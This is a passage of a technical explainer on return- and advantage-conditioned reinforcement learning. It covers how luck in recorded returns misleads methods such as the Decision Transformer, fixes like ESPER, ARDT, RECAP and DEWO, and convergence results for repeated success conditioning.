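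The other objection is that ESPER gives the same label to any two groups with equal average returns, even if they behave differently. If one group of drivers passes a tree on the left, another passes it on the right, and both do equally well, a policy conditioned on their shared average has to cover both behaviours. In theory, this doesn't lower the average return, because merging groups that contain no luck doesn't introduce any. But a network that outputs one steering angle may in practice average left and right and steer into the tree. Conditioning on the summary itself keeps the two behaviours separate.

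### What it costs to remove luck

Outcome conditioning originally needed one network and one fixed set of examples. ESPER adds an encoder, an action predictor, a dynamics model and an estimate of average returns. Dichotomy of Control replaces the dynamics model with a scoring network, but needs an estimate of each summary's value and a model of which summaries are likely.

In both methods, the encoder also trains against an opponent that keeps changing, which can make training unstable. If the opponent learns too slowly, it may fail to detect luck that the labels still contain, and the encoder's loss will be misleadingly low. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the labels no longer contain luck, so a developer needs to test them separately with a freshly trained predictor.

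Neither method combines the good parts of different runs. In the example with two depots and a bridge, no van from the north ever turned east at the bridge, so no group of runs from the north has an average above zero. Removing luck from the label doesn't create the missing combination. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that value-based methods don't share the weaknesses of return conditioning, so a developer who already has to estimate values might prefer one. ESPER clearly beat conservative Q-learning, a value-based method, on both Connect Four and 2048, which is the best reason to choose ESPER instead. A simpler compromise is to train a critic, a model that estimates expected return, and use its estimate as the label.

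### When the luck is a weak opponent

Averages also have a weakness in games against people or other programs. If the opponents in the data played badly, a group's average return measures how well its moves work against bad players.

Suppose the opponents replied at random, and one move earned 6, 6 or 0 points depending on the reply, while another earned 6 or 1. The first move has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, so a policy conditioned on averages prefers it. But against an opponent who always finds the best reply, the first move earns 0 and the second earns 1.

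Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, therefore use the worst case as the label. Their method, ARDT, assumes that the opponent always picks the most damaging reply in the data and that the player then makes the best possible next move. For an action $a_t$ and an opponent's reply $\bar a_t$, the label is

$$\tilde Q(h_t,a_t)=\min_{\bar a_t}\Big(r_t+\mathbb E\big[\max_{a_{t+1}}\tilde Q(h_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

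Two networks learn the minimum and the maximum using regression that weights errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other. The parameter $\alpha$ controls this imbalance. When $\alpha$ is near 0, the method learns the worst case, and when it is 0.5, the method learns the average, as ESPER does.

"Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer" compares ARDT, ESPER and the Decision Transformer at Connect Four, after training all three on a mixture of nearly random and nearly perfect play. The test opponents chose the best move in a fixed share of turns and otherwise played at random.

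| Share of best moves by the opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ESPER beat the Decision Transformer against every opponent, although its lead against the last one was tiny. This experiment, by different researchers, supports the earlier Connect Four result. ARDT's advantage over ESPER was largest against the opponent that played the best move 70% of the time. No method did well against a perfect opponent.

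The results were more mixed for simulated robots with an opponent pushing against their movements. ESPER had a better worst-case return than the Decision Transformer on only five of nine datasets, and did much worse on all three hopper datasets. ARDT beat the Decision Transformer on eight of the nine, though some of those leads were small compared with the variation between training runs.

A worst-case label can also make a policy too cautious. In Connect Four, lowering $\alpha$ towards 0 first improved performance and then hurt it, because the test opponent played at random half the time and the policy was guarding against replies that rarely came. Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent who is trying to beat the policy, but the traffic isn't trying to beat it. The ARDT experiments also had no chance events apart from the opponent's choices, so they don't show how well ARDT handles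 ordinary luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* addresses ordinary luck by averaging over chance events while assuming a strong opponent.

### Missing the target and still improving

The theorem about reliable targets seems to conflict with Russo's guarantee that imitating successes never lowers the success rate. A policy conditioned on a label such as "both parcels on time" can't succeed every time, because the label depends heavily on luck, yet Russo's guarantee covers this policy.

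Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the theorem compares the policy's outcomes with the target, while Russo's guarantee compares them with the behaviour policy's outcomes. The courier firm and slot machine examples cover every combination.

| Label | Target | Policy's average return | Behaviour policy's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each morning's own return | 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
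| Average return of the road | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Average return of the road | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.30 |
| Each slot-machine run's own return | 5 | −5 | −2.17 |

In the first row, the policy misses its target by a wide margin but still improves on the drivers. In the second, it earns exactly what the user asked for, but that is less than the drivers earned. Consistency only means that the user can trust the policy to hit the target, and the user still has to choose a good one. In the last row, the policy misses its target and earns less than the drivers, although Russo's guarantee still holds there for the chance of returning 5.

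A label that depends heavily on luck can still improve a policy, because luck affects how often each action succeeds and Bayes' rule uses those frequencies. The courier firm's success rates for the two roads include the mornings with bad traffic, so imitating successes shifts the policy towards the centre by an amount that reflects those rates. The new policy should not be expected to match the 100% success rate of the runs it learned from; it succeeds on 56.8% of mornings.

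The FrozenLake results fit both theorems. A run returns 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so conditioning the Decision Transformer on a return of 1 amounts to imitating successful runs with a faithful label. With perfect training, it would do at least as well as plain imitation. On the poorest data it did barely better, probably because a single move on slippery ice has little effect on the chance of reaching the goal when the later moves are mostly random.

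Brun and Sun prove that repeated rounds of imitating successes lead to an optimal policy in a broad class of tasks. Even that policy may miss a target of certain success, because the best route through the ice can still end in a hole. This is acceptable for a courier firm that only wants fewer late parcels. But a firm that promises customers a particular rate of on-time deliveries needs a consistent policy, or at least a measurement of the rate its policy achieves for each target.

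## Conditioning on estimated value or advantage

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control sort runs into groups whose labels contain no information about luck. A more direct fix is to train a critic to estimate each action's average return and use that estimate as the label. Most versions subtract the situation's average return, which makes the label the action's advantage.

### A sure 10 against a 1% chance of 100

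Yang and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. If the behaviour policy takes each action half the time, the expected return is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points. We can label an action by comparing this value with the return from one run or with the action's average return.

| Run | Return | Run's return minus 5.5 | Action's average return minus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
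| Gamble, won | 100 | +94.5 | −4.5 |
| Gamble, lost | 0 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| Sure payment | 10 | +4.5 | +4.5 |

A policy trained on the labels in the last column and conditioned on the highest advantage takes the sure 10 every time. The highest label in the third column is +94.5, so a policy trained on that column always gambles and averages 1 point. Subtracting 5.5 from every return still leaves luck in the labels. It only makes the target easier to choose, because a positive advantage means "better than usual" in every situation, whereas a return of 10 may be good in one situation and bad in another.

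Some systems record only whether the advantage is positive. In this example, that nearly fixes the single-run label, since 100 sure payments would be labelled positive for each winning gamble, and the policy would average 9.9. In other cases, it can favour the worse action. Suppose one action gains 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses 19, while another gains 4 or loses 2 with equal chance. The actions average −1 and +1, so a behaviour policy that chooses evenly between them averages 0. The worse action beats 0 in 90% of its runs and the better one in only half, so a policy trained on single-run labels takes the worse action 64% of the time and averages −0.29.

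A critic learns the averages from the same runs, including the lucky ones. If the log contains only nine tries of the gamble for 100, there is about a 9% chance that at least one won. The gamble's recorded average would then be at least 11.1, and a critic that fitted the log exactly would value it above the sure 10. A large network can also memorise how an individual run ended, especially if few other runs passed through a similar situation.

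### How far ahead to count real rewards

Kumar and colleagues trained a policy conditioned on advantage in 2019. They calculated the advantage by subtracting a critic's estimate for the situation from the rewards a run actually earned from that step onwards. This version did much better than their return-conditioned one on all four benchmark tasks they tested. On a simulated lunar landing, it scored 238, compared with about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning. But its labels were the kind in the third column above, so the improvement can't have come from averaging away the luck that followed an action.

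A critic can also replace part of the recorded rewards. If the program counts the real rewards for $N$ steps and uses the critic's estimate from there on, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t).$$

The label still includes luck from the first $N$ steps, while the critic averages over later outcomes. If $N$ runs to the end of the trajectory, this is the label that Kumar and colleagues used. Even with $N=1$, the label for the winning gamble is +94.5, because the gamble is decided in a single step. Removing that luck requires a critic that also estimates $Q(s,a)$, the average return of the action.

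In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) offered both kinds of estimate for a transformer conditioned on advantage. The first is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which averages over all the luck that follows the action. The second blends the formula above over many values of $N$, with weights set by a parameter $\lambda$. They included it because $Q$ is harder to learn than $V$, and because critics that learn only from their own later estimates often fail when rewards are rare. They note that at $\lambda=1$ the label is "functionally equivalent" to the return. A developer who conditions on advantage therefore needs to know which estimate the program uses.

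A short lookahead also lets a policy combine moves from different trips, which removing luck from the label did not. In the courier example with two depots, suppose 100 vans start from each. Fifty of the northern vans reach the bridge and turn west, and all 100 southern vans reach it and turn east to deliver a parcel. The bridge is worth 100/150, or about 0.67 points, and the north depot is worth 0. Driving from the north depot to the bridge has an advantage of 0.67, and turning east there has an advantage of 0.33. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage therefore drives from the north depot to the bridge and turns east, although no van in the log took that route.

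Gao and colleagues also let their critic estimate the value of the best recorded behaviour instead of the usual behaviour. The critic fits $V(s)$ to $r+V(s')$ with a loss that penalises low estimates more than high ones. This works when outcomes are predictable, but the loss doesn't distinguish a good choice from a lucky result. With penalties in the ratio 99 to 1, the situation with the sure 10 and the gamble would be valued at about 37 points, although no policy can average more than 10. The two actions would keep their ranking, but any earlier action that led to this situation would look far too good. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by averaging over luck for each action before favouring the better actions.

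### RECAP: advantage as an instruction to a robot

The best-known recent use is RECAP, a training method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a model that controls two robot arms from camera images and a written instruction.

People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 per step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails, so the return from any point in a successful run is minus the number of steps left. The critic is a separate network that receives the same images and instruction as the policy. It learns from the outcomes of past attempts to predict a probability for each of 201 ranges of return. The average of that distribution is $V$.

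To compute advantages for a particular task, the program looks 50 steps ahead. If the robot picks up a cardboard sheet and a second one happens to stick to it within those steps, the label for the grasp gets worse even if the grasp was good. If a box collapses a minute later, the label stays the same, because the critic's estimate at step 50 should already include that risk. During pre-training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, however, the program uses the return of the whole run minus $V$. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has higher variance, but it needs only one call to the critic, and they found it worked well on large, varied data.

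The program compares the estimated advantage with a threshold for the task and gives the policy only the result, by adding "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot's text input. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where imitation gave a reliable but slow policy, they set it so that only about 10% did. A high threshold on a noisy estimate partly selects lucky moments, just as a high return threshold does. A human operator's corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that experts give good corrections.

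Compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso making and for the harder laundry task, measured on button-up shirts, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on all the main tasks except the harder laundry one. In a separate test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed to do so. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

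Some of the gain on the main tasks comes from additional data and, on some tasks, from human corrections. To test the conditioning itself, Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with a weight that grows with their advantage, succeeded reasonably often but folded much more slowly. A version of PPO also performed much worse. This is good evidence for conditioning as a way of using a critic's estimates. It is weaker evidence about luck, because neither of the other methods conditioned on the raw return or on success alone.

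### Turning up the condition after training

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, supplied the theory on which RECAP builds. They multiply the behaviour policy by a function $f$ of the advantage,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\,f\big(A(s,a)\big),$$

and prove that the result never has a lower expected return than $\beta$ if $f$ is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The argument is short. Under the new policy, the average of $Q$ in a situation is

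$$\frac{\mathbb E_\beta[Q\,f(A)]}{\mathbb E_\beta[f(A)]}\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\beta[Q],$$

because $Q$ and $f(A)$ rise together, and the average of the product of two such quantities is at least the product of their averages. If this holds in every situation, the whole policy is at least as good. The proof requires the true advantage. In the example with the frequent small win and the rare large loss, the chance of a positive single-run label rises as the true advantage falls, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

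The method takes its name from a technique in image generation. A diffusion model produces an image by removing random noise in many small steps. To follow a caption more closely, the program computes each step with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference. Frans and colleagues do the same with an action and a label that marks good actions. If $\pi_+$ is the conditioned policy, a guidance weight $w$ gives

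$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}.$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the behaviour policy, and $w=1$ gives ordinary conditioning. For the courier firm, raising the weight from 1 to 3 increases the centre road's share from 27% to 46% and the average return from 1.32 to 1.36. The developer can try several weights without retraining the network, and so speed up a method that Russo showed could be very slow.

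A larger weight also magnifies the effect of a bad label. In the example with the rare loss of 19 points, a weight of 3 raises the worse action's share from 64% to 85% and lowers the average from −0.29 to −0.71. Amin and colleagues found that high weights pushed the robot towards the edge of the movements in its data, which could make it overly aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold and added moderate weights where that helped.

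In simulation, Frans and colleagues gave every method the same critic. Guidance matched or beat advantage-weighted regression with a diffusion policy on eight robot-arm tasks. On one of them, guidance succeeded 50% of the time and the regression method 16%. In two mazes with random teleporters, guidance succeeded 49% of the time with a simple moving point, the best of the five methods, but only 19% with a four-legged robot, where flow Q-learning reached 38%.

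Guidance can also be used without a critic, by conditioning on a goal that the run later reached. In one giant maze, a weight of 3 raised the success rate from 4% to 30%. In the teleporter mazes, the success rate fell from 46% to 41% for the point and rose from 24% to 35% for the four-legged robot, with considerable variation between training runs. The theorem guarantees an improvement over plain imitation for any weight, but not that a higher weight will beat a lower one over many steps.

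### Predicting what success and failure look like

*Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends outcome conditioning to robot models that also predict what will happen next. The models learn to predict video of a task given a success or failure label. The method, DEWO, uses failed runs only for video prediction and learns actions from successful runs.

DEWO estimates the chance of success more directly than a critic does. It restores an earlier moment from a failed run in a simulator and has the robot continue from there several times. The share of successes shows whether the robot could still recover. If that share drops to zero between one moment and a later one, DEWO keeps the shortest successful continuation from the earlier moment, together with the original failure. Repeating the attempt averages over some of the luck, but a single success that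 DEWO keeps may still be a fluke. On a physical robot, people restore the scene by hand as closely as they can. When the robot is deployed, a critic tracks progress, and DEWO applies guidance towards success only when progress stalls.

They compared the methods on five simulated tasks for a robot hand. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | RECAP | DEWO |
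|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 69.5 | 63.9 | 69.6 | – |
| FastWAM | 80.7 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 82.3 |
| FACT | 64.5 | 70.1 | – | 81.2 |

RECAP's gains on laundry and coffee did not carry over to these tasks. It left one model's performance unchanged and seems to have made the other's slightly worse, though neither model had gone through the advantage-conditioned pre-training of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the hand, where a small change in one finger can upset the whole grip. On $\pi_{0.5}$, RECAP beat fine-tuning on successful runs alone, but only because that fine-tuning collapsed on one task with tongs. DEWO improved FACT by a large margin, but its gain on FastWAM is small enough to be chance, given 750 test runs per model.

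On real robot hands, two rounds of DEWO raised the success rate from 20.6% to 28.9%. Reweighting what a policy already does can't help much where it never succeeds, and the later models never succeeded in the 43 test positions where the first model had failed all ten tries.

### Worst-case values when chance also plays a part

A critic that averages over opponents has the same weakness as ESPER against strong opponents. Tang and colleagues guard against this with a worst-case label, the *minimax return*, but their training procedure can treat a lucky event as one of the player's own choices.

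*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* shows this with a small game. The player can take a sure 8 points or enter a second stage. The opponent then chooses how the player enters it. One choice leads to a good table, where the player's best move pays 15. The other leads there only 10% of the time and otherwise to a poor table, where the best move pays 5. A sensible opponent makes the second choice, so entering is worth

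$$0.9\times5+0.1\times15=6.$$

If the label is the best result the player could reach after each reply, entering is labeled 15, because the good table is possible either way. A policy conditioned on that label enters and averages 6 instead of taking the sure 8.

The paper's method, CART, handles chance, the opponent and the player separately:

$$\bar Q(s,a,\bar a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[r+V(s')\big],\qquad Q(s,a)=\min_{\bar a}\bar Q(s,a,\bar a),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

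The method first averages over chance outcomes for each pair of moves, then takes the opponent's reply $\bar a$ that is worst for the player, and finally takes the player's best action. The order matters, as in implicit Q-learning, because taking the maximum before averaging would make a lucky action look like a good one.

CART had the best average worst-case return in five small synthetic games, ahead of the method of Tang and colleagues and a plain Decision Transformer. The training data contained 100,000 runs of random play and covered every possible run. These results support the calculation but don't show how well CART would learn the values in a game too large to cover.

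### Is it still simple?

People adopted outcome conditioning to avoid estimating values, so adding a critic seems to give up the method's main attraction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, show how well a model can do without one. They noticed that a Decision Transformer takes the whole history of remaining returns as input, although only the latest one matters, and they removed the rest. The smaller model clearly outperformed the original on simulated walking and running, and was competitive with variants that use value estimates. A critic therefore seems to add little on those tasks, where luck plays hardly any part. In the game 2048, where luck matters more, they report only that their model did no worse than the Decision Transformer, which trailed ESPER and conservative Q-learning.

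Users of critics reply that estimating values need not bring back all the difficulties of older methods. Much of the instability comes from critics that learn from their own changing estimates. RECAP's critic instead uses ordinary supervised learning on observed returns. Amin and colleagues found this "simple and highly reliable", although they concede that a more classic critic could be closer to optimal. The policy also still learns by predicting recorded actions. *ExToken* (2026), a later paper on training robot models, describes this as a way to use poor runs without policy gradients. Policy-gradient methods normally need the exact probability of an action, which the process these robots use to generate movements doesn't provide.

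A developer with a critic could also choose whichever action the critic rates highest, without conditioning the policy. But critics often overrate untried actions. Advantage conditioning uses the critic only to label recorded actions, which limits the effect of the critic's errors.

How simple the method stays depends on which critic the task needs. With RECAP's critic, each label still includes the luck from 50 steps, or from a whole run during pre-training. A critic that estimates $Q(s,a)$ can remove that luck, but it is harder to train. When random fading disturbed the rewards in Helson and colleagues' mobile phone network, the Decision Transformer did far worse than conservative Q-learning. With that much noise, a critic is probably worth training, but one that still counts 50 noisy rewards in each label may not be enough.

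## Repeating the procedure and whether luck washes out

A critic removes luck by estimating averages. A developer who can collect new runs can instead run the trained policy in the environment, select its successes, train on those, and repeat. Lucky actions will often fail when the policy tries them again, so one might hope that after enough rounds only good actions, which keep working, will be left among the successes.

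### Playing the slot machines again

In the game with two slot machines and a sure point, a policy trained on random play and asked for a return of exactly 1 uses the small machine a third of the time. Suppose it plays 600 new games, using the small machine in 200 and winning 100 of those, and taking the sure point in the other 400. The small machine accounts for 100 of the 500 games that returned 1, so the next policy, trained on these games, uses it a fifth of the time.

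| Round | Small machine's share, asking for 1 | Average return | Big machine's share, asking for 5 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.17 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.30 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.61 | 1 | −5 |
| 7 | 1/129 | 0.97 | 1 | −5 |

Repeating the procedure removes luck only if some action can reach the target without it, so repetition works with a target of 1 but not at all with a target of 5. The big machine loses half of the new games, but training ignores those games when the target is 5, and no other action ever returns 5.

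When there is just one decision, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\beta(a)\,P(z\mid a)^k,$$

so the action with the highest chance of producing the target takes over, whatever its average return. This is good news for the even-split game, where the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and no target gave a good policy in a single round. Repeated rounds raise the good action's share from 10% to 50%, 90% and then 99%. The final policy still fails one time in ten, because luck remains in the game, but it chooses correctly.

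With a faithful label, the policy also learns to choose the sure point in the slot-machine game, but more slowly. It takes 19 rounds to choose it 99% of the time, compared with seven when the developer asks for exactly 1. If the developer sets the bottom of the scale at −95 instead of −15, it takes 125 rounds.

### Keeping the best runs, round after round

Many developers keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring runs instead of specifying a target return. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when returns are noisy, repeating this selection optimises a quantile of the returns instead of their average. A quantile, such as the median, is a cut-off with a given share of the returns below it.

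Suppose the developer of the slot-machine policy keeps the best 40% of games each round. The half of the big machine's games that return 5 are always kept, so the machine's share grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, until it takes over in the fifth round. If the developer keeps the best 60%, the factor is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so the big machine slowly disappears and the policy settles on the sure point. Goschin and colleagues also propose a variant, Proportional CE, that effectively optimises the average.

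Luck can also come from the starting situation. In an example from Dambreville, half the games begin with a bonus of 2 points, and in every game the player can take 1 more point or leave it. The best 10% of games all begin with the bonus, so the policy learns to take the extra point in those games but gets no training on the others, where it keeps choosing at random. Its average stays at 1.75 however many rounds follow, although 2 is possible. Selecting the best games separately for each starting situation would fix this, but Dambreville points out that this isn't possible when there are many situations.

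### Where repeated success conditioning ends up

Russo's guarantee that imitating successes never lowers the success rate covers a single round and doesn't say where many rounds lead. Brun and Sun answered that question. Their update applies the same reweighting in every round:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{V_k(s)},$$

where $Q_k$ and $V_k$ are the values of the action and the situation under the policy from round $k$. They proved that the policy's expected return converges to that of the best policy using only actions that the first policy sometimes took.

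The proof is by contradiction. If some action stayed 1% better than the policy's average forever, its probability would grow by 1% every round and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The gap between the best available action and the average must therefore close in every situation, and a policy that no available action can improve on is the best one. The theorem requires the initial policy to have a positive expected return from every situation, because the update would otherwise divide by zero.

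Fresh data can even help join parts of different runs. In the example with two depots and a bridge, no northern van ever delivered a parcel, but a policy that sees only the current situation learns from the southern vans' successes to turn east at the bridge. If the new policy still sends some northern vans to the bridge, they will now deliver their parcels, and the next round of training can use those successes.

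### How many rounds it takes

For a single decision with returns between 0 and 1, Brun and Sun show that the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best available return after at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

rounds, rounded up. Here $D$ is the first policy's probability of choosing a best action, and $E$ is the best action's average return divided by the second-best action's. The first expression is usually smaller, but it grows without limit as the two actions become equally good. The second doesn't depend on how close they are.

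For the two arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Starting from an even choice, the policy needs 55 rounds to close half the gap to the best possible success rate. It needs 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time, which puts it within 0.0001 of the best rate. The formula guarantees a success rate that close only after 461 rounds, about twice as many as the policy needs here.

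The courier firm would need 15 rounds before its policy took the centre road on 99% of mornings. With 100 new mornings per round, that is more than four years of deliveries. The firm could already see from the log which road had the better record.

The guarantee is much weaker for longer tasks. For tasks that discount later rewards, Brun and Sun give a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^p$ on the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, where the exponent $p$ depends on the task. Suppose each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the best available action is worth at least 0.5 in every situation under the first policy. Then $p$ is about 98 in the paper's simplest version of the bound. Coming within 0.1 of the best return could take more than $10^{98}$ rounds, so the bound is useless for planning. Brun and Sun stress that these are worst-case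 limits and that typical tasks may converge faster.

Russo's reservation about finite logs applies in every round. If the developer tries the two nearly equal arms only 100 times per round, about 50 successes determine the next policy. Chance typically moves each arm's share of those successes by about seven percentage points, while the better arm's advantage moves it by half a point. Eventually one arm has no successes in a round, and the policy can never choose it again. There is roughly a 27% chance that the lost arm is the better one.

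With 1,000 tries per round, this risk falls below one in 10,000, but 230 rounds then take 230,000 tries. Pulling each arm about 27,000 times and comparing the averages would identify the better arm with 99% reliability, with less than a quarter as many tries.

### Asking for several things at once

In all of these examples, the developer asked for the same outcome in every round. Upside-down reinforcement learning and goal-reaching methods usually train one policy for many targets instead. The program labels each run with the outcome it achieved, even if the policy was given a different target, so a run that misses its target and reaches another by luck becomes a demonstration of how to reach the second one.

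Suppose the developer makes one change to the slot machine version that worked, adding a second target. After the first round, the developer asks for 1 in half of the new games and for −6 in the other half. A policy asked for −6 always plays the small machine, which pays 1 half the time, and the program treats those wins as examples of how to earn 1. When asked for 1, the policy uses the small machine 1/3 of the time after the first round and 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3 of the time after the next three, and the share keeps rising towards 1. Its average return for that target falls from −0.17 to −0.75, −1.1 and −1.33.

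Nobody wants to lose 6 points, but a robot may well need to reach many different places. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) give an example with two places and two actions. Each action leads to its own place 60% of the time and to the other place 40% of the time. The best policy takes the action that matches the requested place and succeeds 60% of the time.

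If training starts from this policy and the program asks for each place 50 times, 50 runs end at the first place. In 30 of them the policy took the matching action, and in the other 20 it was aiming for the second place and missed. The next policy therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52.$$

The policy stays at 52% in every later round. A policy that starts by choosing at random also reaches 52% after one round and stays there. "Diverge" in the paper's title means that training can move away from the best policy, even when it starts from that policy.

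They also prove a more general result. Suppose that one step before the end of a run, two targets have no best action in common, but every action has some chance of reaching either target. Then the method can't converge to the best policy, even with more data. It learns both targets from the same pool of actions, and if almost all of that pool is best for one target, almost none of it is best for the other.

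Brun and Sun's theorem still holds, because their update improves a policy using its own runs. If the developer kept only the runs in which the policy aimed for the first place and reached it, all 30 would contain the matching action.

### Averaging first, then improving

Eysenbach and colleagues describe each round of multi-target training as two steps. With $e$ for the target and $p(e\mid s)$ for how often the policy was pursuing it in situation $s$, the first step mixes the policies for all targets:

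$$\bar\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_e p(e\mid s)\,\beta(a\mid s,e).$$

The second step improves this mixture separately for each target:

$$\pi(a\mid s,e)\propto\bar\beta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,e).$$

Here $Q(s,a,e)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for target $e$ if the mixture chooses all later actions. The mixing made the new policies worse than the old ones in the example with two goals. For some tasks, every further round provably lowers the chance of reaching the target.

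Mixing data from different targets does no harm if the targets take the policy through different situations. It can help if they call for similar actions, because the pooled data give less noisy estimates. It causes problems when targets call for different actions in the same situation. In a bandit with three tasks, one task needs action 1, while another succeeds 40% of the time with action 3 and 30% with action 1. Repeated training finds the best policy for the first task but leaves the other two with worse policies than before.

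Their correction removes the mixture from the result. Besides the usual conditioned policy $\pi$, the developer trains a second policy $\pi_N$ to imitate all the actions without seeing the target. The ratio of the two shows how much an action helps with a particular target, and the new policy applies this ratio to the old policy for that target:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,e)\propto\beta(a\mid s,e)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s,e)}{\pi_N(a\mid s)}.$$

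In the slot-machine game with targets of 1 and −6, this brings back the falling shares of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9. In the two-place example, a policy that starts by choosing actions at random takes the matching action 99% of the time after 12 rounds.

For longer tasks, the proof also requires filtering the data. A run made for one target can serve as an example for another only if the policies for the two targets would have produced it with nearly the same probability. Eysenbach and colleagues left this filter out of their experiments. On a set of goal-reaching benchmarks, the correction improved the median result by 3%. The improvement was about 149% when they skewed the actions in the data, and about 62% when they made some goals much more common than others. Good results on a balanced benchmark may therefore not carry over to a robot that spends most of its time on one task.

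A developer who cares about only one outcome doesn't need the correction. They can instead condition the policy on that outcome every time it collects data, so there is no second policy to mix in.

### When actions nearly always work

Goal-reaching methods still produce useful robots. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the reason. If every action has one fixed result, repeated training converges to the best policy for all targets that it can learn from the data.

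They also prove that small amounts of chance do little damage. In the example with two places, if each action works 99% of the time instead of 60%, training settles at a 98% success rate, when 99% is possible. If each action works 90% of the time, it settles at 82%.

The general result holds for any fixed number of rounds. For unlimited rounds, the proof requires either that the runs start from every combination of situation and target that matters, or that each of those combinations has only one best action. The general case remains open. Outside nearly deterministic tasks, a tiny change in the odds can greatly change how well the trained policy performs.

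Their analysis also covers the common practice in upside-down reinforcement learning of storing the best runs and setting similarly high target returns when collecting new ones. This helps if the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and every label refers to the end of the run. Successes gradually fill the store, the target return becomes 1 every time, and training turns into the single-target method that converges. The practice can hurt if high returns are rare even with the best actions and trying for them often ends badly, as with the big slot machine.

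### Old runs and deliberate exploration

Repetition only works with new runs. If the developer filters the original log again, the filter keeps the same wins, including the small machine's 100, and that machine's share stays at a third. Mixing old and new runs slows progress. If the developer keeps every game from every round, the small machine's share falls from 33% to 25%, 21% and then 18%, instead of to 20%, 11% and then 6% with new games alone.

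New runs provide no information about an action the policy no longer takes. A simple remedy is to choose a random action in a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. This change let Štrupl and colleagues prove their result for unlimited rounds near determinism without the two special conditions. However, the random choices prevent the policy from ever becoming fully optimal. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and one good action out of two, it takes the good action at most 95% of the time.

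The harm can be much greater when the actions are nearly equal. For the arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, making 10% of choices at random pushes the policy back towards an even split faster than selection moves it away. Even with unlimited data in each round, the policy eventually chooses the better arm only 54.5% of the time. If only one choice in 1,000 is random, that share rises to 97.5%.

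Random choices also let some luck back into the training data. In the slot-machine game with a target of 1 and 10% random choices, the policy averages about 0.57 during training. Turning off the random choices afterwards raises the average only to 0.88, because some random plays on the small machine won and became training examples. A developer can reduce this effect by lowering $\varepsilon$ over time, provided each round has enough runs to keep good actions from disappearing by chance.

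The developer first has to choose a suitable target. If the developer asks for 5, random choices will keep producing games with the sure point, but none of those games will count as a success. If the developer wants a single yes-or-no outcome, asking for it every time and training on fresh runs is enough to make progress, and a little exploration protects against bad samples. With several goals and unreliable actions, more rounds can make the policy worse unless the developer also corrects for the mixing.

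## Language models trained on correct answers and on written feedback

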